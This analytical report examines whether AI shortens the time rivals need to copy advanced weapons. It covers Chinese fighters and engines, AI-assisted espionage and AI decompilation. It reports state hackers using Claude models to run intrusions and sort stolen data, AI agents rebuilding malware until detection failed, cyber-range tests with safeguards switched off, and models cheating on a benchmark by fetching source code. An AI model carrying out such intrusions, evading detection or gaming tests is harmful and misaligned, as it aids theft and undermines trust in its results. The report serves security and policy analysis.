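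A legal transfer was slow too. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to build its Spey engine. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues report in *Powering Proliferation*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, that Chinese production was expected to start in about ten years but didn't start until 2013. China had the drawings, the tools and the maker's help, so a lack of information can't explain most of the delay. Politics explains some of it, since Western governments restricted arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

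Two cases can't settle whether complexity makes weapons harder to copy. By 1906 Germany had some of the world's best steel and chemical firms, while China in the 1990s had built only Soviet-designed combat aircraft from the 1950s and 1960s. China may have been slow because it started further behind, and not only because the F-22 is more complex than a battleship. Gilli and Gilli reply, in effect, that these explanations are connected, because a poor starting point matters more when the weapon is complex. The Stasi results fit this, since stolen information helped most in sectors already close to the leader.

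They also cite an American study that estimated it would cost $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after it had stopped, a quarter of the procurement cost of the original 194 aircraft. But much of that money would presumably go on tooling and suppliers, so Fogbank is better evidence of lost know-how.

### The replies

The article disputed the views of Michael Horowitz, among others, whose theory of diffusion stresses money and organisational change. He had written that copying a specific technology isn't hard, and that links with commercial industry could make military technology more "lootable". Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) replied in the same journal, *International Security*, and Gilli and Gilli answered them there. If the hardware is easy to copy, the length of a lead depends on how willing a rival is to reorganise its forces. If it is hard to copy, even a government that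 wants the weapon and has reorganised its forces can wait a decade for an engine.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli responded in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably little, even though a Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, American professors have written about the engineering since the 1980s, and Russia and China both studied the wreck from Serbia. They added that being second may be worth little, because one small defect can reveal an aircraft to a modern radar.

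That answer is convincing for a fight between one J-20 and one F-22. It is less convincing for a war in which J-20s also face the older fighters of China's neighbours, or in which J-20s far outnumber F-22s, since enough inferior copies can still end most of a lead.

Other political scientists told Gilli and Gilli that a sufficiently determined state can copy a complex weapon. Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills take a very long time to learn, however much a government wants them. Gilli and Gilli think successes such as Stalin's bomb depended on the simpler technology of the time. By the 1970s, they say, the Soviet approach no longer kept up.

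### China's record since 2019

Gilli and Gilli's forecast that China would not erode American military-technological superiority "any time soon" has held up poorly. In *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, Bronk (2026) judges that Chinese air power poses a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance in the air than it did in 2020. At that time China had about 50 J-20 fighters, which RUSI considers relatively immature, and was building about 20 a year. By mid-2025 it had around 300 in service, and by the end of that year it was reportedly building about 120 a year of an upgraded version that RUSI calls technologically mature. On current trends it will have about 1,000 by 2030. These figures are estimates from open sources.

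China's other programmes have moved quickly too. A second stealth fighter, the J-35, is in early production. In 2025 China flew at least two prototypes of next-generation fighters, which Western analysts call the J-36 and J-50. It also builds the J-16D, a fighter adapted to jam enemy radars. Outside China, only the US Navy and Australia fly a comparable aircraft, so China is now ahead of most of the West in radar-jamming aircraft.

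Engines have improved more slowly. The WS-10, which China developed with the help of Russian technology, now powers much of its fighter force. China began work on the WS-15 in the late 1990s and first flew it in a J-20 in 2022. FlightGlobal described it as the J-20's probable engine, and *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026), an opinion article from Air Power Asia, later reported that it is in serial production and powers the aircraft. If so, China fielded an engine in the same class as the F-22's about twenty years after the F-22 entered service.

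It is uncertain whether the WS-15 matches the American engine. Chinese state television claims a maximum thrust of 18.5 tonnes for the WS-15, similar to that of the engine in the F-35. But 19FortyFive cautions that peak thrust is a poor guide to how an engine performs in service. Steve Russell, who runs advanced projects at the American engine maker GE Aerospace, said in September 2025 that Chinese engines were catching up but needed an overhaul after hundreds of hours, compared with thousands for American ones. His company sells engines and he was arguing for investment in the next generation, so his estimate may be too harsh. Holderness and colleagues, using evidence up to about 2022, estimated that Chinese engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones. China can partly make up for short-lived engines by building more of them.

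China may have made its greatest progress in air-to-air missiles. RUSI describes the newest ones as world-class and says that China makes them on a large scale. Even the J-10C, a medium-weight fighter, carries the long-range PL-15. So far only the J-16 carries the larger PL-17, and it does so externally, but the J-36 could probably carry it internally. A missile has far fewer parts than a fighter and its engine needs to work only once, so Gilli and Gilli's theory would predict faster progress here. Good missiles also make a fighter's poor engine matter less, because a pilot who can fire from further away has less need to outmanoeuvre an opponent.

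### Copying, hiring and domestic research

China's progress came from both copying and its own research. Its early work relied heavily on foreign technology. Chinese engineers reverse-engineered Su-27 technology that Russia had supplied and based the WS-10 engine on it, which annoyed Moscow. But copying has become less useful as China has neared the technological frontier. No other country has fielded an aircraft like the J-36, so China had none to copy. In 2017 Chinese analysts blamed the country's lag in engines on a strategy of imitating instead of gradually building its own knowledge. This resembles the finding that Stasi thefts displaced East German research.

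China has also obtained tacit knowledge, which can't be written down, by hiring people who had it. A count of stolen files would miss these transfers. Russian engineers advised Chinese factories in person, and RUSI reports that significant numbers of experienced former Western aircrew have trained Chinese pilots. Holderness and colleagues describe a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, who recruited experts at Western aerospace firms partly so that they would come and talk to Chinese engineers.

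As of about 2022, Chinese firms were making engines on advanced machine tools imported from Germany, Japan and Italy. Importing the tools saved the firms from having to learn to build such machines, but left them exposed to an embargo.

*Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded that China had succeeded as a fast follower and was leading in several technologies. Roggeveen's *China's Military Is Now Leading* (2026) goes further and describes a country moving from imitator to leader in various fields, citing the September 2025 parade in Beijing as evidence. Parades are weak evidence, though, because photographs don't show an aircraft's sensors or software, as Gilli and Gilli point out. When Iran displayed its supposed copy of a captured American drone, the model had no landing gear.

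China's record therefore supports the mechanism in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* better than its forecast. China did need decades of practice, and it did best with missiles and worst with engines. But the practice produced results sooner than Gilli and Gilli expected, and once China had a working design, it increased production sixfold in five years. Their theory covers how long a follower takes to reach a good first copy, and explains much less about what happens afterwards.

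China has also worked on countermeasures. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) quotes an analyst who describes a Chinese strategy that combines the stealth programme with heavy investment in air defences. Building better radars doesn't require a stealthy airframe or a WS-15 engine, so being hard to copy doesn't protect the F-22 from them.

### Which obstacles AI could remove

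Gilli and Gilli thought in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition. They wrote before language models could do much engineering, so an analyst shouldn't rely on that view today. It is more useful to ask separately whether a follower lacks written knowledge, practical skill, test data or industrial plant.

AI should help most with papers, manuals, patents and code that are hard to find or understand. A model can search foreign literature, translate it and explain design choices that look odd. It can't recover knowledge that nobody recorded, as with Fogbank.

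AI may weaken the thesis most in software. Gilli and Gilli observe that complexity has moved from hardware into software, and that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons. They expected this to make copying even harder. But code is text, and a follower with too few experienced aerospace programmers may be able to use AI to write and check much of it. If so, the part of a fighter that was hardest to copy in 2019 could become one of the easier parts. The follower would still have to learn how its own aircraft behaves in flight, because software written for the F-22's airframe and engines won't work in a J-20.

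Practical skill is harder to replace. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, explains that written instructions are never complete and that people usually need tacit knowledge to apply them. Workers acquire this knowledge by working alongside someone more experienced, so experts' time limits training. A model that answers a trainee's questions could free some of that time, but it can't give the trainee a feel for welding.

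Tacit knowledge can also become written knowledge. In the early twentieth century, manufacturers analysed what skilled craftsmen did and broke it into steps simple enough for an assembly line. Ford, which pioneered the method, let anyone publish its practices, and other industries copied them. AI could do something similar by recording experts at work and turning the recordings into instructions or machine settings. The leader would probably benefit first, since it has the best experts to record. But knowledge that only its experts had held would then be in files that a spy could steal. Andrea Gilli told Gady that 3D printing could make some parts easier to copy, because it puts technical details into a digital file for a standard machine, but he didn't think it would work for whole engines or radars.

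AI could even make a follower's position worse. If a firm gives its junior engineers' work to AI, fewer of them will gain the experience that senior engineers need. This could happen in the leading country as well, and the lack of experience would matter most when engineers faced a kind of failure that was new to the AI.

Test data comes from wind tunnels, radar ranges, engine stands and flights. Computer models have a mixed record as a substitute. When the American F/A-18 developed a problem that models had failed to predict, the manufacturer needed extensive ground and flight tests to fix it. AI can choose better tests and find patterns in the results, and might have found the fault in the WS-15 engine sooner, but someone still has to run the engine until it breaks. A follower could steal the leader's test data, but data about the leader's aircraft would be only partly useful for its own.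 China now has hundreds of J-20s producing data every day, and a state with three prototypes can't get that advantage from a model.

The need for industrial plant is the obstacle that AI changes least in the short run. A model can help lay out a factory or get more from an existing machine, but it can't make an inaccurate milling machine accurate.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four obstacles accounted for three years of the twelve-year gap between the F-22 and the J-20. If AI made the work on written knowledge ten times faster and did nothing else, the gap would fall to 9.3 years. If it also halved the time for skill and test data, the gap would be 6.3 years, and plant would account for almost half of it. Nobody has measured the real split, and the obstacles overlap in practice.

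### Can a language model replace weapons expertise?

Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI will lower the barrier of tacit knowledge. Models trained on open scientific literature, they say, may guide less experienced staff through work that once needed specialists. No one has to build a weapons model for this to happen, because companies already compete to make general models better at science and engineering. In the worst case, they write, the best systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

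Montgomery, whose work on the Soviet bomb appears above, is more sceptical. Allison and Herzog report his view that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, just as complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed the adoption of earlier ones. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because most states already have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine had drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone force. The analogy fits simple weapons better than a nuclear bomb or a jet engine, because the hobbyists already had the practical skill and could buy the parts.

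Allison and Herzog support their case with a simulation. They score the world's ability to detect a secret nuclear programme at 50 and a state's ability to hide one at 20. They then assume that AI steadily improves the ability to hide, while detection improves in occasional jumps. The outcome depends on the growth rates they choose, and they present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. It doesn't measure how much a language model helps anyone with hands-on work. They acknowledge that current models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's.

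Exam results don't show whether a model helps with hands-on work, because exams mostly test written knowledge. A controlled trial would be better evidence. Researchers could give novices the same hands-on task, let a randomly chosen half use a model, and count how many in each group complete it. Even a large effect might not carry over to complex weapons, because such a trial tests one person on one task over days or weeks. Gilli and Gilli argue that the main obstacle to copying these weapons is the need for an organisation of thousands of people who have worked together for years.

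### What would show the thesis failing

The clearest sign that AI speeds copying would be a state with little relevant experience fielding a complex weapon much faster than the baseline of four to six years in a national emergency, or ten or more otherwise. The state would have to do this without large numbers of foreign experts, since they could supply the missing skill without AI. The weapon would also have to work. For a fighter engine, better evidence than an air show appearance, because it is harder to fake, would be hundreds of aircraft flying with the engine and thousands of hours between overhauls.

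India began work on a fighter engine in the mid-1980s, as China did, and is still far from fielding one, according to Air Power Asia. Its Tejas fighter flies with an American engine, and its planned stealth fighter will also use a foreign engine at first. If India fielded a reliable engine of its own within five years, with AI doing much of the design and analysis, the barrier posed by tacit knowledge would look much lower than Gilli and Gilli believed. The same result in a country that had never tried to build a fighter engine would be even stronger evidence.

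If China quickly built a rival to the next American fighter, that would be much weaker evidence about the thesis. China now has the factories, test data and experienced engineers that it lacked in the 1990s, so by Gilli and Gilli's own argument it should copy faster, with or without AI.

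## What AI adds to espionage

Espionage mainly shortens the second of the five stages of catching up, which is getting information, and it can help with the third, which is understanding it. A spy working through computer networks must get in, find what matters in a large haul of files, and turn those files into knowledge that engineers can use. A weapons programme gains nothing unless that last task succeeds, but most of the public evidence about AI concerns getting in.

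### Getting into a network

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its Claude models to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

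If people used to do all of this work and now do 10 to 20 percent of it, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations. It can then target every supplier of a weapon instead of two or three, which makes it more likely that at least one of them has something useful. This doesn't make the follower's engineers work any faster.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's account, because the company published no technical data with it.

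AI has also reduced the skill an intruder needs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic traced attacks on roughly fifty organisations to two people it described as undergraduates in Hunan, China. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the ability to coordinate AI agents, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes the most dangerous users. More states may therefore be able to steal weapons data, but those that could not do so before often lack the engineers to use it.

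The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has produced the best measurements of how well AI can break into a network. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI researchers reported that it finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

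AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the earlier range and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer.

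Three conditions made the test easier than a real theft. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing this kind of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Of these, the missing safeguards matter least to a state, because it can already run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without any safeguards. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber ability, and the AI Security Institute later found that the gap had narrowed. It warned that this didn't show whether open models would match the large gains in ability of spring 2026. If they do, a spy service could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra within a year or so, however tightly OpenAI restricts Astra itself.

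The absence of defenders matters more. When nobody is watching a network, an intruder can make many noisy mistakes, any one of which might otherwise raise an alarm and end the operation. But real defenders also miss a lot. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, sent authorised hackers against two infrastructure organisations and gained deep access to both. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one of them detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but an analyst shouldn't assume that a security team would have reversed AISI's result.

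The security firm Irregular tested models on real software and hardware, which is closer to what a spy would face. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", so the best-protected systems may have been out of reach for GPT-6 Astra. These results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cyber capability. That rating is for models that can attack well-protected real systems with new methods and without human help.

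So far most real attackers have used AI for ordinary break-ins. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Companies that neglect basic security, including some that make parts for weapons, are most at risk from these attacks.

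### Finding what matters in the haul

A company's entire email archive consists mostly of routine messages, such as lunch plans and invoices. Most of the benefit of the Stasi's thefts also came from a few items, so sorting the useful material from the rest matters a great deal.

AI can already do much of this sorting. In the 2025 campaign, Claude searched a technology company's databases, picked out proprietary information and ranked it by intelligence value. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the data, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. In a separate test of intelligence analysis, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview sets of documents with a median length of about 37,000 words. The model produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes, while a human analyst would need about 2.5 hours just to read that much.

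At those speeds, one person would need about 6,800 hours, or nearly four working years, to read 100 million words of stolen files. One copy of the model would need about three weeks. Twenty copies running in parallel would need about a day, so a spy service no longer has to choose which files to read.

AI can process stolen files quickly and still misjudge their value. Some of the "critical discoveries" that Claude reported to the Chinese hackers were public information. Even after reading every file, a model has to be told which problem is holding up the thief's own engineers. The head of Carl Zeiss Jena could tell the Stasi exactly what his firm lacked, but a spy service cut off from the weapons designers can give them a well-sorted archive that answers none of their questions.

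### Turning files into knowledge

Models are fast at working out how software functions. Digital Today reported an AISI test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes 22 seconds, while a human expert might have taken about 12 hours. The model was roughly 70 times faster, but this was a single task with a checkable answer. Models have also become better at weapons software. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier they would have been worse at optimising a drone or the software on a missile, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

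Thieves who use AI still face the limits that slowed earlier ones, above all the lack of tacit knowledge. They also have to check that a model's explanation of a design is right, and for hardware the only sure check is often to build the design and test it.

### A theft of drone technology

One Russian espionage operation involved all three tasks. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-20006 (GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", is its label for people who misuse AI). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) links the group to Russian state espionage. Anthropic says this fits public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. One of the operators spoke Russian.

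The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats were the most frequent targets, and drone technology came second. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted a military drone maker. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel internet access, partly to reach drone manufacturers staying at the hotels.

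The group's most valuable known theft for a weapons programme was a complete software development kit (the code and tools engineers need to build products on top of a system) for a drone vision system. The group spent several days reverse engineering the vision system and recovered its architecture (how the main parts fit together), its hardware parts list, the suppliers the maker depended on, and details of an unannounced product.

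AI did much of the work in the operation as a whole. The group used it to choose targets, carry out parts of the intrusions, and extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the product no longer detected it. The human operators mostly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions.

The case account does not show whether the files reached a Russian drone designer, or whether Russia built or improved any weapon with this material. It also does not show how much of the reverse engineering Claude did, or how long the work would have taken without AI. Anthropic can see only what passes through its own models, so it would probably have missed anything that happened later in a Russian factory. Russia may already have had some of the information, since its forces can examine the drones they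 shoot down.

The Russian group's operation went further than the Chinese campaign of 2025. Anthropic described Claude sorting stolen data by value in the Chinese campaign, while the Russian group went on to work out how a specific military product was made, and needed less human approval. The Russian group used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its stronger Fable or Mythos models, so a spy service could probably do more by December 2026 than this group did.

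Unlike AISI's test, the Russian case also provides evidence from networks with working defences. Security products detected the group's tools, but the group rebuilt them and continued. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get past new detections faster than defenders can deploy them. However, it doesn't report how often the group failed, and a drone component maker probably has weaker security than a government weapons laboratory.

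### How AI helps the defenders

A model that can break into a network can also help defenders find its flaws before attackers do. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). OpenAI has also given vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly because ordinary models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

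Attackers may still gain more at first. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). One likely reason is that an attacker loses very little if an AI agent crashes a server, while a defender who makes the same mistake may stop a factory. Fixes also protect only those who install them, and a small supplier with one IT manager can stay exposed for months after a fix appears.

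AI can help to catch insiders as well as outside hackers. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says AI may help defenders spot unusual activity on a network. Such activity would include an engineer suddenly downloading drawings from another team's project.

Spies are so rare that most of an AI monitor's alarms will be false. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and the monitor flags 80 percent of spies and 1 percent of everyone else. The monitor will flag four spies and about 100 innocent people. Investigators can check about 100 names much more easily than 10,000, but they can't treat a flag as proof. And a patient spy who takes only files that the job requires may never look unusual.

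Defenders can also plant false data. AI should make this much easier, because a model can write hundreds of plausible reports or slightly altered drawings, though there is little public evidence on how well this works. Even the suspicion of false data slowed the Soviet bomb project. False data delays a thief most when the only way to check it is to build and test. Suppose a thief steals five versions of a part, only one of them genuine, and needs two months to test each. On average the thief will need to test three versions to find the genuine one, which takes six months instead of two. AI can read all five in minutes, but it can't identify the genuine one by reading if they are equally plausible on paper. The owner's own engineers might also use a false drawing by mistake.

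The strongest protection, which predates AI, is to keep data on isolated networks that don't connect to the internet. The most secret weapons programmes do this, and a hacker in another country can't reach those networks remotely, however good the AI. But isolation is rarely complete, since people have to move some data in and out. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) describes guidance that the NCSC published in May 2026 on systems that pass information between classification levels. Each such system is a possible way in. An insider can also carry files out by hand, as Klaus Fuchs did, and AI can then help to sort and interpret them.

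Data also leaks through a programme's suppliers. Many firms that make parts for a secret aircraft do ordinary business by email. AI-assisted spying should therefore weaken the secrecy of commercially made weapons, such as small drones, more than that of nuclear warheads. Warheads would also be much harder to copy, even for someone who had the files.

Spies also target the AI models themselves. Unlike a stolen weapon design, which still has to be built, a stolen model file can be the finished product.

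### Counting a theft in months

To judge what a theft does to a lead, an analyst should ask which stage of catching up the stolen material shortens, and by how many months. For each stage:

months saved = T × k × q

T is how long the stage would have taken without the theft, and k is the share of the stage's work that the stolen material replaces. q is a discount for absorptive capacity, ranging from 0 for a follower that can't use the material to 1 for one that can use it fully. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical theft, similar to the Russian one, by a follower that would otherwise need 24 months to copy a drone vision system. For getting information, q is 1 because copying files takes no engineering skill.

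| Stage | T (months) | k | q | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Understanding it | 8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Building | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fielding | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | | | 6.4 |

The theft cuts the lead from 24 months to 17.6. It shortens building slightly, because the follower knows from the parts list what to order. It doesn't shorten fielding, because the follower still has to train drone crews, and a development kit doesn't help with that.

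The values of k and q are judgements, but the Stasi study gives a rough guide to q. If q is 1 for the quarter of East German sectors closest to West Germany's level, the study's estimates imply about 0.17 for the third-closest quarter and close to 0 for the quarter furthest behind. These numbers come from civilian industry and could be quite wrong for weapons. A follower that can't understand the files at all saves nothing, even if it gets them within a day.

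In the table's example, if AI made the theft itself complete and instantaneous, k for the first stage would rise from 0.9 to 1 and the follower would save another 0.4 months. If AI instead helped the follower's engineers understand the files, raising q from 0.6 to 0.9, the follower would save another 1.4 months. A better break-in tool adds little if a spy service can already get in, but much more if the service would otherwise fail to get the files.

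The total is also an upper limit, because stages overlap and a month saved at one may not bring the fielding date forward. If the follower is waiting for camera chips, its engineers can finish understanding the design two months early and still field the copy on the same day. The analyst should also subtract whatever the follower would have learned anyway, by examining a captured drone, buying the product or working out the answer with its own AI.

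A follower that steals details of an unannounced weapon can start work before the leader fields it. If a spy learns of a new drone nine months before it enters service, the lead could be up to nine months shorter, even if the follower copies no faster than before.

Stolen details can also speed up a countermeasure. Knowing how a drone recognises its targets could help an army hide from it, which might be worth more than a copy of the drone. The months saved this way should be subtracted from C, the time needed to find and field a countermeasure, rather than from the copying time.

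An analyst usually doesn't know whether a theft has happened. If there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has the files in this example, the average saving is about 1.9 months and the average lead is 22.1 months. But the actual lead will be about 17.6 months if the rival has the files and about 24 months if it doesn't, so it is better to report both figures with their probabilities.

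## What AI adds to reverse engineering and rebuilding

A follower with a captured weapon or stolen files has to recover the weapon's software, the shape of its parts and the materials in them. It then has to make the parts, test the result and produce it in quantity. Public measurements of how much AI helps are plentiful for software, scarcer for shapes and rare for materials and the later steps. Nearly all come from civilian objects, such as open-source programs and ordinary mechanical parts.

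### Recovering software

Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler turns it into machine code that a processor can run. A captured weapon normally contains only the machine code. Compiling discards variable names, comments and much of the structure, so many different source programs could have produced the same machine code. A decompiler reconstructs one of them from the machine code. Traditional decompilers, such as the US National Security Agency's Ghidra, follow fixed rules. Their output is usually accurate but hard to read, and it often won't compile again. A language model can rewrite that output as ordinary-looking code with plausible names.

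Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested eight decompilation methods that use language models. They compiled 500 functions (short pieces of a program that each do one job) written in the language C, each in 90 ways for nine types of processor, and had every method try to recover source code from all 45,000 results. The best method produced code that behaved correctly in 58 percent of cases, and the next best did so in 35 percent. For the simplest embedded processors, which resemble the chips in many small drones, the best method's score fell to 41 percent.

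Results were much worse for programming languages other than C. In a smaller test with 50 functions per language, a model that could correct its work once after seeing the compiler's error messages recovered 59 percent of the C functions, but at most 27 percent of those in C++ and 13 percent of those in Ada. The Ada result matters because older American military software uses a lot of Ada, which the US Defense Department commissioned.

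A state could probably do better than this. The general-purpose models in these tests had at most 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the best models of late 2026, and Kohli and colleagues found that larger models recovered more. However, their 500 functions came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. To avoid that problem, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) uses a benchmark of newly written programs, averaging about 16,900 lines each.

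The best models can match skilled people at understanding a small program. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored everyone on the same seven-point scale. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as the ten best people on each program. These models took 10 or 11 minutes on average, while the people took 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other. The models were therefore four to seven times faster, which is far less than the 70-fold speed-up AISI found, but AISI tested a single task and this study used repeated runs. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so a weapons laboratory could run it in private.

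Weaker models sometimes produced confident nonsense. In 17 runs a model scored no points, and in about 70 percent of those it had barely looked at the program before writing a full report. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that an AI's explanation of a weapon's software is right.

Weapons software can also be far longer than these test programs. The strongest models in the comparison read widely through the program and seldom went back to check, which works only if it all fits into the model's working memory. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 2 to 39 percent, depending on the type of program, were too big for a memory of one million tokens (words or parts of words). At roughly ten tokens a line, the F-22's 1.7 million lines of code would fill that memory 17 times.

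### Errors that are hard to see

Small error rates add up in software as they do in hardware. If a model recovers each of a program's 300 functions correctly 99 percent of the time, about three will be wrong. An engineer can fix those three quickly after finding them, but finding them is harder than fixing them, and language models can make the search more difficult.

When a traditional decompiler can't resolve something, it leaves a visible placeholder, while a language model tends to fill the gap with something plausible. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) compared the two approaches on 291 functions from real software libraries. The output of Ghidra, a traditional decompiler, compiled for 75 percent of the functions and behaved like the original for 74 percent. After a specialised language model had rewritten that output, 90 percent compiled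 but only 62 percent behaved like the original. Almost every failure with Ghidra alone was easy to detect because the code didn't compile, whereas more than a quarter of the functions the model rewrote compiled but behaved differently from the original.

Ordinary testing can miss these errors. In one case, a recovered function passed all ten tests supplied with it but gave the right answer on only 66 of 100 new inputs. A missile with a fault like that might pass every bench test and still miss its target. GLM-5.2, a more capable general-purpose model, did less damage when it rewrote another decompiler's output, reducing the share of matching functions from 78 percent to 71 percent.

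A rewritten program can also mislead a state looking for a countermeasure. Liu and colleagues tested 287 functions with known security flaws. In about 9 percent of them, the specialised model's version no longer crashed on the input that crashed the original. Engineers who searched that version for a way to disable the weapon could miss a weakness in the real one.

### Copying behaviour without reading the code

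If the maker has encrypted or locked the machine code, a follower may still be able to run the device and write new software that does the same things. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this with 200 programs, from small utilities to large database and video software. Each model got a working program and its manual, with no access to the code inside, and had to write a replacement. In May 2026, none of nine models produced a replacement that passed every test, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on only 3 percent of the programs. It has since had several stronger successors, so these scores are weak evidence of what models could do by December.

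Another result from the study is probably less outdated. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, three of them cheated on 20 to 36 percent of the programs, mostly by looking up the original source code. A weapon's source code is not on the internet, so a model's success at copying public software can overstate how well it would copy a missile's software.

Chips pose a similar problem. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested AI agents in 432 trials in which they had to rebuild a circuit by sending signals to its pins and observing what came back. A replacement can match the original on every input tried and still differ on the next one. Circuits also remember earlier signals, so the response to an input may depend on what came before it. A follower that can't examine the inside of a chip therefore can't be certain it has tried enough sequences.

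### Recovering shapes and materials

To copy a part's shape, engineers scan the part to get a cloud of points on its surface, which software can join into a mesh of small triangles. A mesh is good enough for a picture or a simple 3D print but awkward to change. For manufacturing, engineers want a computer-aided design (CAD) model that records the steps for constructing the part, such as drawing a circle, extending it into a cylinder, and cutting a hole through it. They can then resize the hole by changing one number.

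This record is in effect a short program, so a language model can write it. Most AI systems write the whole program at once, without checking the shape it produces. *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that adds one operation at a time and compares its shape with the scanned one after each step. *CADReasoner* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly edits its program to reduce the differences between the two shapes. *StepCAD* (2026) combines a language model with a search guided by geometry, and *PrimitiveCAD* (2026) works from the cloud of points instead of a mesh.

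These systems still make errors, and tests can overstate their accuracy. According to *CADReasoner*, most earlier methods used points taken from a perfect computer model of the part. Real scans contain noise, missing patches and slight misalignments, and some add or omit holes. Kabisov and colleagues say that turning an existing shape into an editable model still takes substantial expert effort.

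A model can score very well and still make a serious error. Researchers often measure how much of the recovered shape overlaps the original. If a shaft is 20 millimetres across and the model makes it 20.1, the two overlap by 99 percent, but a tenth of a millimetre can be enough to ruin an engine part. A scan also can't show how much variation the designer allowed, so a follower doesn't know which dimensions it must match exactly.

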